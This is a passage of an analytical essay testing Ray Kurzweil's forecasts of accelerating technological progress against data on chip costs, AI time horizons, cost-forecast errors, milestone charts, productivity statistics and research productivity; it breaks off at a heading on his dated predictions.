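Progress has been faster in the recent data. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar across all AI chips sold has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The plausible range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, and Kurzweil's 2024 figure of sixteen months lies just outside it. Growth was only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar rose at a rate of nearly a doubling per year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A trend fitted only to the later period would be close to Kurzweil's. The fall in doubling time from 2.5 to 1.7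 years does not necessarily mean that hardware progress sped up, because the recent series counts bit-operations and weights chips by sales, while the older one compares chip models at a single precision.

Older data fit Kurzweil's forecast better. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues examined six long records of how much information machines could store, transmit and process, and what each of these cost. The engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled the records, five of which start in the nineteenth century. In all six, the team could reject a constant doubling time and found that doubling times had shrunk, as Kurzweil said.

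The team then tested which kind of faster-than-exponential curve fitted best. The candidates included Kurzweil's double exponential, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials with one change of rate between them. The two-part curve did best on five of the six records and Kurzweil's came third overall, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. The curves almost coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterward. If the two-part curve is right, computing's growth rate rose once and then stayed constant, which would fit the chip data since 2006 better than ever-shorter doubling times do.

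### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

AI developers have increased the computation they use much faster than chips have become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, and multiplying this by 3.5 gives 5.2, close to the observed growth. Measured in doublings, roughly three-quarters of the increase came from higher spending. With a fixed budget, training computation would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

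The distinction affects Kurzweil's date of 2045. In the AI Impacts reconstruction, that date requires machines to match humanity's raw computation during the 2030s. The chips in Epoch AI's data cost buyers about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $240 billion at a yearly rate. At the average price, $240 billion buys about 4 × 10^22 eight-bit calculations per second, while Kurzweil's estimate for humanity is 10^26. If spending stayed at this level and chips kept improving at the recent pace, one year's purchases would reach 10^26 in about 2045. If spending also doubled every two years, they would reach it in about 2036. The brain estimate is very uncertain, but on these figures Kurzweil's hardware timetable depends as much on growth in spending as on improvements in chips.

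The price of using AI has fallen faster than cheaper chips alone can explain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. Better chips, better algorithms and market forces all contributed. The study also attributes much of the progress in top scores to the use of more expensive models, so anyone who follows only record scores will overestimate how fast the capability that a fixed sum buys is improving.

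### Costs outside computing

Kurzweil's broader claim is that technologies in general improve exponentially. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment, computer hardware and beer. The data covered 10 to 39 years of inflation-adjusted unit costs and production figures for each technology. The test used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecast with what followed.

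"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" compared six rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. In the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's was close behind. The costs of many other products followed a curve of the same shape as that of computers, though computer costs fell unusually fast.

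The two laws perform similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20 per cent with every doubling of total production, and total production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, and nobody can tell from the cost data alone whether time or production is responsible. But if the next doubling takes six years, Wright's law predicts a fall of less than 4 per cent a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7 per cent.

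Historical data contain few such slowdowns, so they provide little basis for choosing between the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too. Kurzweil's forecast extends curves through time, so if Wright's law is closer to the truth, his curves will continue only as long as people keep buying more and more of the product.

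*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) covers 66 technologies. Average yearly cost declines ranged from 1 or 2 per cent for some metals and household appliances to about 39 per cent for transistors and 57 per cent for DNA sequencing. Over fifty years, a decline of 2 per cent a year makes a product 2.7 times cheaper, while the transistor's rate would make it about 70 billion times cheaper.

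Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no lasting trend. Exponential improvement is therefore common outside computing, but it is far from universal and usually much slower than in computing. These results also do not show that improvement generally accelerates, because both the generalised Moore's law and the model that Farmer and Lafond use give each technology a constant average rate.

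Unit cost is also an incomplete measure of progress. A modern television does far more than one from 1950, so its price understates the improvement. The price of a modern power station includes safety and pollution controls that earlier ones lacked. Researchers can include only technologies with consistent records over many years, which favours products that stayed on the market.

### How far off a projected date can be

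Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how much a forecaster should trust such trends. They described the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + a random shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and σ is the typical size of a shock. A year of unusually slow progress shifts the future path because the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If costs instead returned to a fixed trend line, the shocks would cancel out and distant forecasts would be much more reliable.

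For a forecast τ years ahead from *m* years of data, the variance of the error is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets, τ, comes from the shocks that accumulate between now and the forecast date. It would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second term, τ²/m, comes from uncertainty about the drift. A small error in the estimated yearly rate has a larger effect with each year of projection, but more data would reduce that error.

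For σ = 0.15, 20 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (20 + 20) = 0.9, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.95. Because *y* is a logarithm, the real cost will be within a factor of 2.6 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time.

To convert an error in the forecast logarithm of a technology's cost into an error in the date it will reach a target cost, a planner divides it by the logarithm's yearly decline. If the cost halves every two years, its natural logarithm falls by 0.35 a year, and an error of 0.95 shifts the date by about three years. If the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, the logarithm falls by only 0.105, and the same error shifts the date by nine years.

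Farmer and Lafond also found that faster technologies have larger shocks, which removes most of the advantage that their speed gives in predicting dates. Across their data, σ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. This gives a σ of 0.28 for a technology whose cost halves every two years and 0.10 for one whose cost falls by 10 per cent a year. The typical date errors in the same example are then five years for the faster technology and six for the slower one.

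Here are the results for five individual technologies, again for a forecast 20 years ahead from 20 years of data.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | σ | Typical error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 years | 0.24 | 3 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 1.5 years | 0.38 | 5 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months | 0.83 | 6 years |
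| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years | 0.15 | 9 years |
| Polystyrene | 6% | 12 years | 0.09 | 9 years |

Even these errors are too small. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The simplest correction is to multiply the errors in the last column by 1.4, the square root of two, which gives four to thirteen years. Farmer and Lafond added a term that carries part of one year's shock into the next, because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

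Their test also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because they dropped the thirteen technologies that showed no clear improvement in the full records, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Even so, progress at the longest horizons was somewhat slower than forecast.

By this standard, the eight- or nine-year lag in Kurzweil's computing formula is not extraordinary. Given a century of data and the volatility of computer memory, a forecast 25 years ahead is typically off by about five years, or seven after the correction. Kurzweil's mistake was to publish single dates without a margin of error.

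### Solar power and DNA sequencing

Solar power is one of the steadier cases. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 on, the cost fell by about 10 per cent a year, with an interruption of several years in the 2000s, when shortages of materials pushed prices up. An analyst who looked only at those years might have concluded that the trend was over.

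Farmer and Lafond expected the 10 per cent decline to continue to 2030. Their central estimate for that year works out at about $0.15 a watt, with a two-in-three chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They gave a 5 per cent chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Nagy and colleagues had earlier forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the time of the forecast, so solar power in 2030 could be far cheaper than that or twice as expensive.

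In a 2009 interview with the Computer History Museum, Kurzweil said that world solar production had doubled every two years for twenty years and was only eight doublings away from meeting all of humanity's energy needs. At that pace, eight doublings would take sixteen years, until 2025. He added that sunlight supplies 10,000 times more energy than people use, so the resource would not run short.

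Kurzweil was nearly right about how fast solar power would grow. World solar generation increased about a hundredfold between 2009 and 2024, doubling every two and a quarter years. But he overestimated its initial share. To supply all the world's energy after eight doublings, solar would have had to supply 0.4 per cent of it in 2009. It supplied only about 0.1 per cent of the world's electricity and an even smaller share of all energy, so it was ten doublings from supplying all the world's electricity. In 2024 it still produced less than a tenth of that electricity.

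The remaining doublings are also harder than the earlier ones. Raising solar power's share of electricity from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent requires some more panels, but raising it from 40 to 80 per cent also requires storage for the night and winter, new power lines and the replacement of working power stations. Because a market share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must follow an S-curve even if panels keep getting cheaper at the same rate.

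DNA sequencing improved much faster and far less evenly. Kurzweil often cites the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Halfway through its planned fifteen years, he says, the project had finished 1 per cent, and sceptics called it a failure. But output was doubling every year, so the project was only seven doublings from completion. It finished on time, as an exponential forecast would have predicted but a linear one would not.

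The same view would have been wrong a few years later. Between 2007 and 2011, new machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel cut the cost of sequencing a human genome about a thousandfold. The next tenfold reduction took most of the following decade. If the cost had instead kept falling at the average rate that Farmer and Lafond measured, sequencing would have become about 4,400 times cheaper in ten years.

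The error formula shows how uncertain this forecast was. With σ at 0.83 and 13 years of data, the standard deviation after ten years is about 3.5, a factor of 33 in either direction. The forecast fall in cost therefore ranges from 130-fold to 150,000-fold, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to be of much use. The actual fall was smaller than even the low end of that range, though within two standard deviations. Most of the progress came in one burst, which the average rate obscured. In Kurzweil's terms, a new paradigm arrived and then matured, and no successor was ready to keep up the pace.

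### How fast AI systems are improving

AI capabilities have no natural unit such as dollars per watt, so researchers have had to construct one. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It runs AI systems on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success, and reads off the length at which a system succeeds half the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This does not mean that the system can work for an hour, or that it is reliable.

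In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

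Estimates of the doubling time from the same data vary with the period measured. METR's January table gives about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress could be continually accelerating, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, or it could have sped up once, around 2024, as in the two-part curve. METR's series includes few early models and the later period is short, so the data are not yet sufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

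The estimates also depend on the method used. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, used a stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that this length was doubling every 4.2 months.

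The projected dates are sensitive to the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At 89 days per doubling, AI systems would go from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon in about ten months. At 196 days, they would take 22 months. Both projections assume that month-long tasks are harder only because they are longer.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The method needs tasks that a system often fails, because the curve has to pass through the 50 per cent point. When a system succeeds at almost every task, METR can tell only that its horizon is long. METR can extend the range by adding longer tasks, but it must then find out how long skilled people take to do them, which is slow and expensive when each attempt lasts days or weeks.

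The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by using tests of different difficulty, so the harder tests can still distinguish between systems that get nearly full marks on the easier ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists a score of 167 for that model. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the earlier pace, with no clear further acceleration since.

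The index has no doubling time, because its zero point is arbitrary and a score of 160 does not represent twice as much as a score of 80. But Cunningham and colleagues found that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which allows a rough conversion. A gain of 15 points a year corresponds to 3.3 doublings, equivalent to training with ten times as much computation each year. Tripling algorithmic efficiency and using five times as much computation should add about 18 points.

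The same conversion shows how much of the trend depends on growing budgets. If training budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips and better algorithms would together still add about 10 points a year. Even that estimate may be too high, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that improve their algorithms.

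## Measures of progress as a whole

If the rate of progress doubles every decade, technology as a whole should have advanced about six times as fast in 2026 as in 2000. Trends in single technologies cannot show whether it did, because some sped up, some slowed down and some never improved, and there is no agreed way to combine them. People who believe change is accelerating have used very different measures. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists intelligence, calculations per dollar, economic growth, energy use relative to mass and the timing of historical milestones, among others.

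"Six times as fast" can refer to the percentage growth rate or to the amount added each year. If productivity grew by 1 per cent in 2000, a sixfold increase in the rate means growth of 6 per cent in 2026. For the amount added each year to increase sixfold over those 26 years, productivity must grow steadily by about 7 per cent a year, whereas growth of 1 per cent a year would increase that amount only 1.3-fold. Either change would be noticeable in national statistics.

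### Milestone charts

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is his chart "Countdown to Singularity", which shows the intervals between milestones shrinking. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present.

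To show that he had not picked events to fit, Kurzweil made a second chart from fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. Much of this material came from Theodore Modis, the physicist who expects progress to follow an S-curve. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) says he collected lists from thirteen sources, looked for dates where events clustered, and averaged the clusters into 28 "canonical" milestones, which the table sorts by age.

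| Years before 2000 | Number of milestones | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 2 | Big Bang, first stars |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 3 | origin of life |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3 | Cambrian explosion, first mammals |
| 10 million to 100 million | 3 | first primates |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2 | first stone tools |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4 | *Homo sapiens*, control of fire |
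| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3 | rock art, agriculture |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | writing, democracy |
| 100 to 1,000 | 3 | printing, steam engine, electricity |
| 10 to 100 | 1 | transistor, nuclear energy |
| under 10 | 1 | internet |

Between a hundred and ten billion years ago, every tenfold span of time contains two to four milestones. Any list with that spacing produces a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. For example, if a list has three events in each tenfold span, at 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years before the present, each interval is about 54 per cent of the age of the event that begins it. A fixed percentage appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

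Real acceleration could produce this spacing of milestones, but so could compilers who know more about recent times and give each era similar space in their lists. Modis's sixth milestone combines the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles, which took more than 200 million years to appear. He puts the transistor and the internet in separate milestones, although he dates them only 45 years apart.

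Combining many lists of milestones reduces the effect of individual compilers' biases, but it cannot remove a bias they all share, and they all looked back from the same period. Modis acknowledges that such lists may reflect personal biases. For a new version of his list, described in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. The few scientists who contributed had seen his list first and suggested only one or two additions each. He took another 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which was trained on human writing.

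The straight line also conflicts with Kurzweil's own doubling time. If each interval between milestones is a fixed share of the time left until the present, the intervals shrink to nothing and the rate of change becomes infinite today. If the rate instead doubles every decade, and milestones came once a year in 2000, they came about once in a thousand years in 1900, and the points would curve steeply upwards towards the past. Kurzweil could answer that doublings used to take longer, but then the chart does not support the ten-year figure. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that a singularity on such a curve looks near no matter when the curve is drawn.

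A better test is to keep the old list and see whether new milestones arrive when predicted. Modis assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and he defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so the added complexity is just the inverse of the interval. He fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped logistic curve to these values, and both fitted about equally well except at the last point. The final intervals in his list are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, so the only evidence of a slowdown in these data is that the last interval is barely shorter than the one before.

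The exponential curve put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic curve put the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis saw no event since the 1990s comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy, and took this as evidence against the exponential curve. But a defender of Kurzweil could propose the smartphone or gene editing, and the method has no rule for deciding whether they qualify as milestones.

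In the 2025 paper, Modis added AI as a milestone, dated it to 2023 and ranked it with the internet. That date is fourteen years after the first milestone predicted by the exponential curve and ten years before the first predicted by the logistic curve. His revised fit puts the next milestone in about 2050, and he still thinks change is near its peak.

The evidence that change sped up is better over the very long run. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years after they took up farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate rose in two large jumps, thousands of years apart. These estimates support acceleration across human history but not a regular doubling of the pace each decade, and they don't cover the years since 2000.

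### Economic output

Economists measure technical progress across a whole economy with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If a factory produces 2 per cent more with the same workers and machines, its total factor productivity has risen by 2 per cent. The measure also picks up better management, changes in regulation and errors in the data, but it does not require anyone to decide which inventions count as milestones.

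Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, traced American productivity back to the nineteenth century in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. By his estimates, total factor productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by only 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1.0 per cent in the internet years from 1994 to 2004, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the following decade.

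Gordon attributed the decline to the kinds of inventions available. Electricity, running water, the car, antibiotics and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life between 1870 and 1970. Many of those changes, such as replacing horses with engines or freeing households from carrying water, could happen only once. Computers mostly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, which make up a smaller part of what people spend money on. The American writer Freddie deBoer takes this view of the present in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, arguing that digital progress remains easy and physical progress hard.

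The productivity record supports Gordon's account of the past. His pessimism about the future also depends on his judgement that no coming technology will have effects as broad as electricity's, which past data cannot establish. The slowdown was not limited to America. *Stagnation vs Singularity* (McKibbin and Triggs, 2019) reports that productivity growth had flattened in most economies despite rapid technical advances.

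In the January 2001 version of his essay, Kurzweil wrote that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, the limit he said American policymakers had set. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this forecast with US growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

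Slow economic growth does not by itself disprove fast technical progress, because output may respond only weakly to better technology. If output per worker rises with the seventh root of technology, for example, technology can improve by 7 per cent a year while productivity grows by only 1 per cent. A thousandfold improvement in technology over a century would then make workers only 2.7 times as productive. Under this assumption, the 20,000 years of progress that Kurzweil forecasts could still happen, but with only an ordinary effect on living standards.

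### How much the statistics miss

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2024 that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. He argued that much of the gain is missing from the statistics because many digital products are free. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought an IBM 7094 computer in 1963 for $3.1 million, the full price counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for a few hundred dollars.

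The comparison is partly out of date because US statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. Real output therefore rises when a new computer does more for the same price. The adjustment is imperfect, and it does not capture free services.

Kurzweil estimated that missing value from the time people spend on social media. If someone could earn $20 mowing a lawn but watches videos instead, the videos must be worth at least $20 to that person. Valuing the time at the minimum wage, he estimated that Facebook was worth $287 billion to American users in 2020. For all social media, he calculated more than $1 trillion a year, compared with the $36 billion of advertising revenue that official figures count.

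Even if that estimate is right, it is far too small to support Kurzweil's forecast. A trillion dollars was about 5 per cent of American output in 2019. If social media created all of that value over fifteen years, it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The calculation also ignores what people did before social media. Americans watched several hours of television a day in the 1970s, and the same method would assign a huge uncounted value to that viewing.

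Estimates are smaller when researchers ask people to choose between money and a service. In 2019 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered to pay people to give up Facebook, and estimated that counting its value would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year since 2004.

In 2017, Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, examined the argument that unmeasured digital goods explain the slowdown in American productivity after 2004. Without the slowdown, yearly output would have been about $3 trillion higher. The largest published estimate of the uncounted value of internet technologies was less than a third of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries. If unmeasured digital goods were the cause, the slowdown should have been greater where people produced or used more information technology, but it was not.

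Statistics missed much of the older progress too. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, showed in the 1990s that official price indexes had overlooked most of the fall in the cost of artificial light since 1800. Mismeasurement could hide an acceleration only if the missed share of progress has grown, and by enough that actual growth is 6 or 7 per cent when measured growth is about 1 per cent.

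### Why cheaper computing may add less and less

The Australian economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), asked how a thousandfold improvement in computers over twenty years would affect the economy. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. Or digital technology might replace older methods in one industry after another, as it had in photography and music, and those industries would improve as fast as computers.

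How much improvements in computing add to economic growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, meaning how strongly its use responds to its price. Suppose computing makes up 5 per cent of all spending, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, or grows about 41 per cent a year. Computing then adds about 2 percentage points to economic growth (5 per cent of 41). After twenty years it is about a thousand times cheaper. If each halving of the price raises its use only 1.4-fold, an elasticity of 0.5, spending on computing falls 32-fold. Its share of spending is then below 0.2 per cent, and it adds only about 0.06 points to growth, even though computers are still improving at the same rate.

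If demand grows exactly in step with the fall in price, the share stays at 5 per cent and the contribution to growth also stays the same. If demand grows faster than that, computing takes up a growing share of the economy, and total growth rises towards computing's own rate. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. In 2005 he judged it to be slightly above 1, since information technology had gained a larger share of investment but still drove only a small part of the economy.

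Quiggin returned to the subject when the same question came up about AI. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), he republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, where he had set out the argument about elasticity. He posted the review again, with an added introduction, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 2026). By then he thought that information technology's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant for decades. He thought AI was somewhat more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but wrote that nobody could be sure.

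### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2017) turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He first looked at American consumer spending in 89 categories since 1929. Categories with rapidly falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. A small group of digital products gained share, but there was no consistent evidence that falling prices were the reason.

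Faster growth through consumer spending would level off at the growth rate of the information sector, so a true singularity, in which growth keeps rising without limit, has to come from production. In Nordhaus's model, firms combine labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly. If this capital can easily replace labour, it does more and more of the work, including producing more capital. In one simulation, the workforce stays constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25, so firms shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, and wages rise rapidly even though capital receives almost all income.

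Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear in the data if the American economy were on this path.

| Expected sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity is close to 1, and the data cannot show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
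| Capital receives a growing share of national income | Its share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| The stock of capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | It does, mainly because of intellectual property; the share of computer equipment fell in the latest period | Positive |
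| Productivity is surging in industries that use information technology, even if statistics understate how much that technology has improved | There was no broad surge up to 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus used the two positive results to calculate when economic growth might pass 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity. In the simulation, this happens when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Starting from roughly 40 per cent and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away.

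These dates are weaker evidence than the negative results. Nordhaus extended both trends at their past pace, but growth accelerates in his own model, so his projections could miss a late surge. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected, though Nordhaus marked one of those only as ambiguous. The negative results also end around 2014, long before companies used AI on a large scale. They show that forty years of rapidly improving computers had not set off the process, but a technology able to replace much more human labour might still do so.

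### The rising cost of progress

Nordhaus measured the effect of progress on the economy. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, examined how much research it takes to produce that progress. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who produce that growth. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so the figure also includes spending on laboratories and equipment.

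Computer chips gave the clearest result. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end each doubling needed 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

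Chips still improved at about the same rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. Each researcher also achieved more in absolute terms. Twenty-one or so doublings multiplied the number of transistors per chip about three-millionfold, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, so each researcher added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in a year as one did in 1971. Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth, so they count going from 1,000 to 2,000 transistors as the same achievement as going from 1 billion to 2 billion.

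The findings make an acceleration across all of technology harder to believe. With research productivity halving every thirteen years, research effort had to grow about fourfold from 2000 to 2026 to keep growth constant. A sixfold rise in the growth rate would have required at least 24 times the effort. At the average pace since the 1930s, about 4 per cent a year, research effort would have grown only threefold. Kurzweil expects better tools to make up the difference, but tools improved throughout the period in which Bloom and colleagues measured the decline.

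AI could change this by supplying research effort without more people. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes two recent attempts to find out. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find there too. METR studied unpublished data from Anthropic and guessed that AI caused most, perhaps 80 per cent, of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Both could be right, because AI could add research effort fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty, at least for a time.

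### Counting inventions and papers

In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, used a list of events much as Kurzweil had, but reached the opposite conclusion. He took about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person had peaked in 1873 and declined since. By his count, the world was producing about seven important innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. American patents per person had peaked in 1915.

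Dividing by population accounts for much of the disagreement. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate of innovation per person meant about twelve times as many innovations a year. Kurzweil's forecast is about total progress, not progress per person. Huebner's list may also include too few recent inventions, because historians need time to recognise which ones matter. Patent numbers are an imperfect measure because they also change with the law and companies' legal strategies.

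More recent work uses citations, which cover millions of papers and do not depend on a historian's choice. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, a study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Their measure, the CD index, is based on who cites a paper in the five years after it appears. If later authors cite the paper without citing the older work it built on, the paper has made that work less relevant and scores close to 1. If they cite both, the paper has added to existing knowledge and scores close to −1.

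Average disruptiveness scores for papers fell by more than 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field examined. Scores for patents fell by about 80 to 90 per cent between 1980 and 2010. The averages fell because the total number of papers and patents grew so much while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed roughly constant.

Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty records caused most of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing both that paper and its references, so the paper scores 1 if it is cited at all. Such entries are more common among older papers, often because the database failed to record the papers' references. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, most of the decline disappeared. Jeffrey Macher and colleagues found a similar problem in the patent data, which left out citations to patents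 from before 1976. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they account for papers without references.

The dispute matters less for Kurzweil's forecast than it may seem, because neither side found that disruptive work has become several times more frequent. Progress could still speed up with a constant number of breakthroughs a year if breakthroughs were getting larger, but citations do not measure their size.

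### What recent productivity figures can show about AI

American productivity has lately grown faster than in the 2010s. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour worked rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly figures vary a lot, however, and over the full year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 1.9 per cent. Growth averaged 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has averaged about 2.1 per cent a year since 1947, so the recent pace is a return to normal.

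The larger an effect is, the sooner it can show up in such data. Suppose productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year. A lasting increase of five points, roughly what a sixfold acceleration would mean, would be obvious within a year, but an increase of half a point would take about sixteen years to distinguish from the usual variation. The figures are therefore strong evidence against a sixfold acceleration in measured productivity since 2000, but very weak evidence about whether AI has begun to help.

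AI's early contribution was probably small enough to be hard to detect. In a survey from late 2024, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that American workers who used generative AI saved about 5 per cent of their working hours. Because many people did not use it, the estimated gain for the whole workforce was only about 1 per cent, or half a percentage point a year if spread over two years. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology.

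Larger claims would be easier to test. Elon Musk has forecast double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months, and an OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon expects US growth of more than 5 per cent in 2027. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 to see which results would be surprising. Growth at an annual rate of 5 per cent in a single quarter would be within the normal range, so it would not show that AI had changed the economy. A rate of 10 per cent would be well outside that range, although a rebound from a crisis could also produce it.

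## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have scored

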